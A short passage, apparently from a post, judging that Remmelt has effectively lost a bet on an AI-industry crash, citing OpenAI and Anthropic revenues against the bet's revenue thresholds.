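- Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter

Remmelt has effectively lost the bet. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned far more than these amounts in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and Anthropic had already earned $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025. But he had said that the most plausible crash would be in investment, while subscription revenue mostly held up. The bet measures only revenue, so he could have lost it even if the crash he expected had happened.
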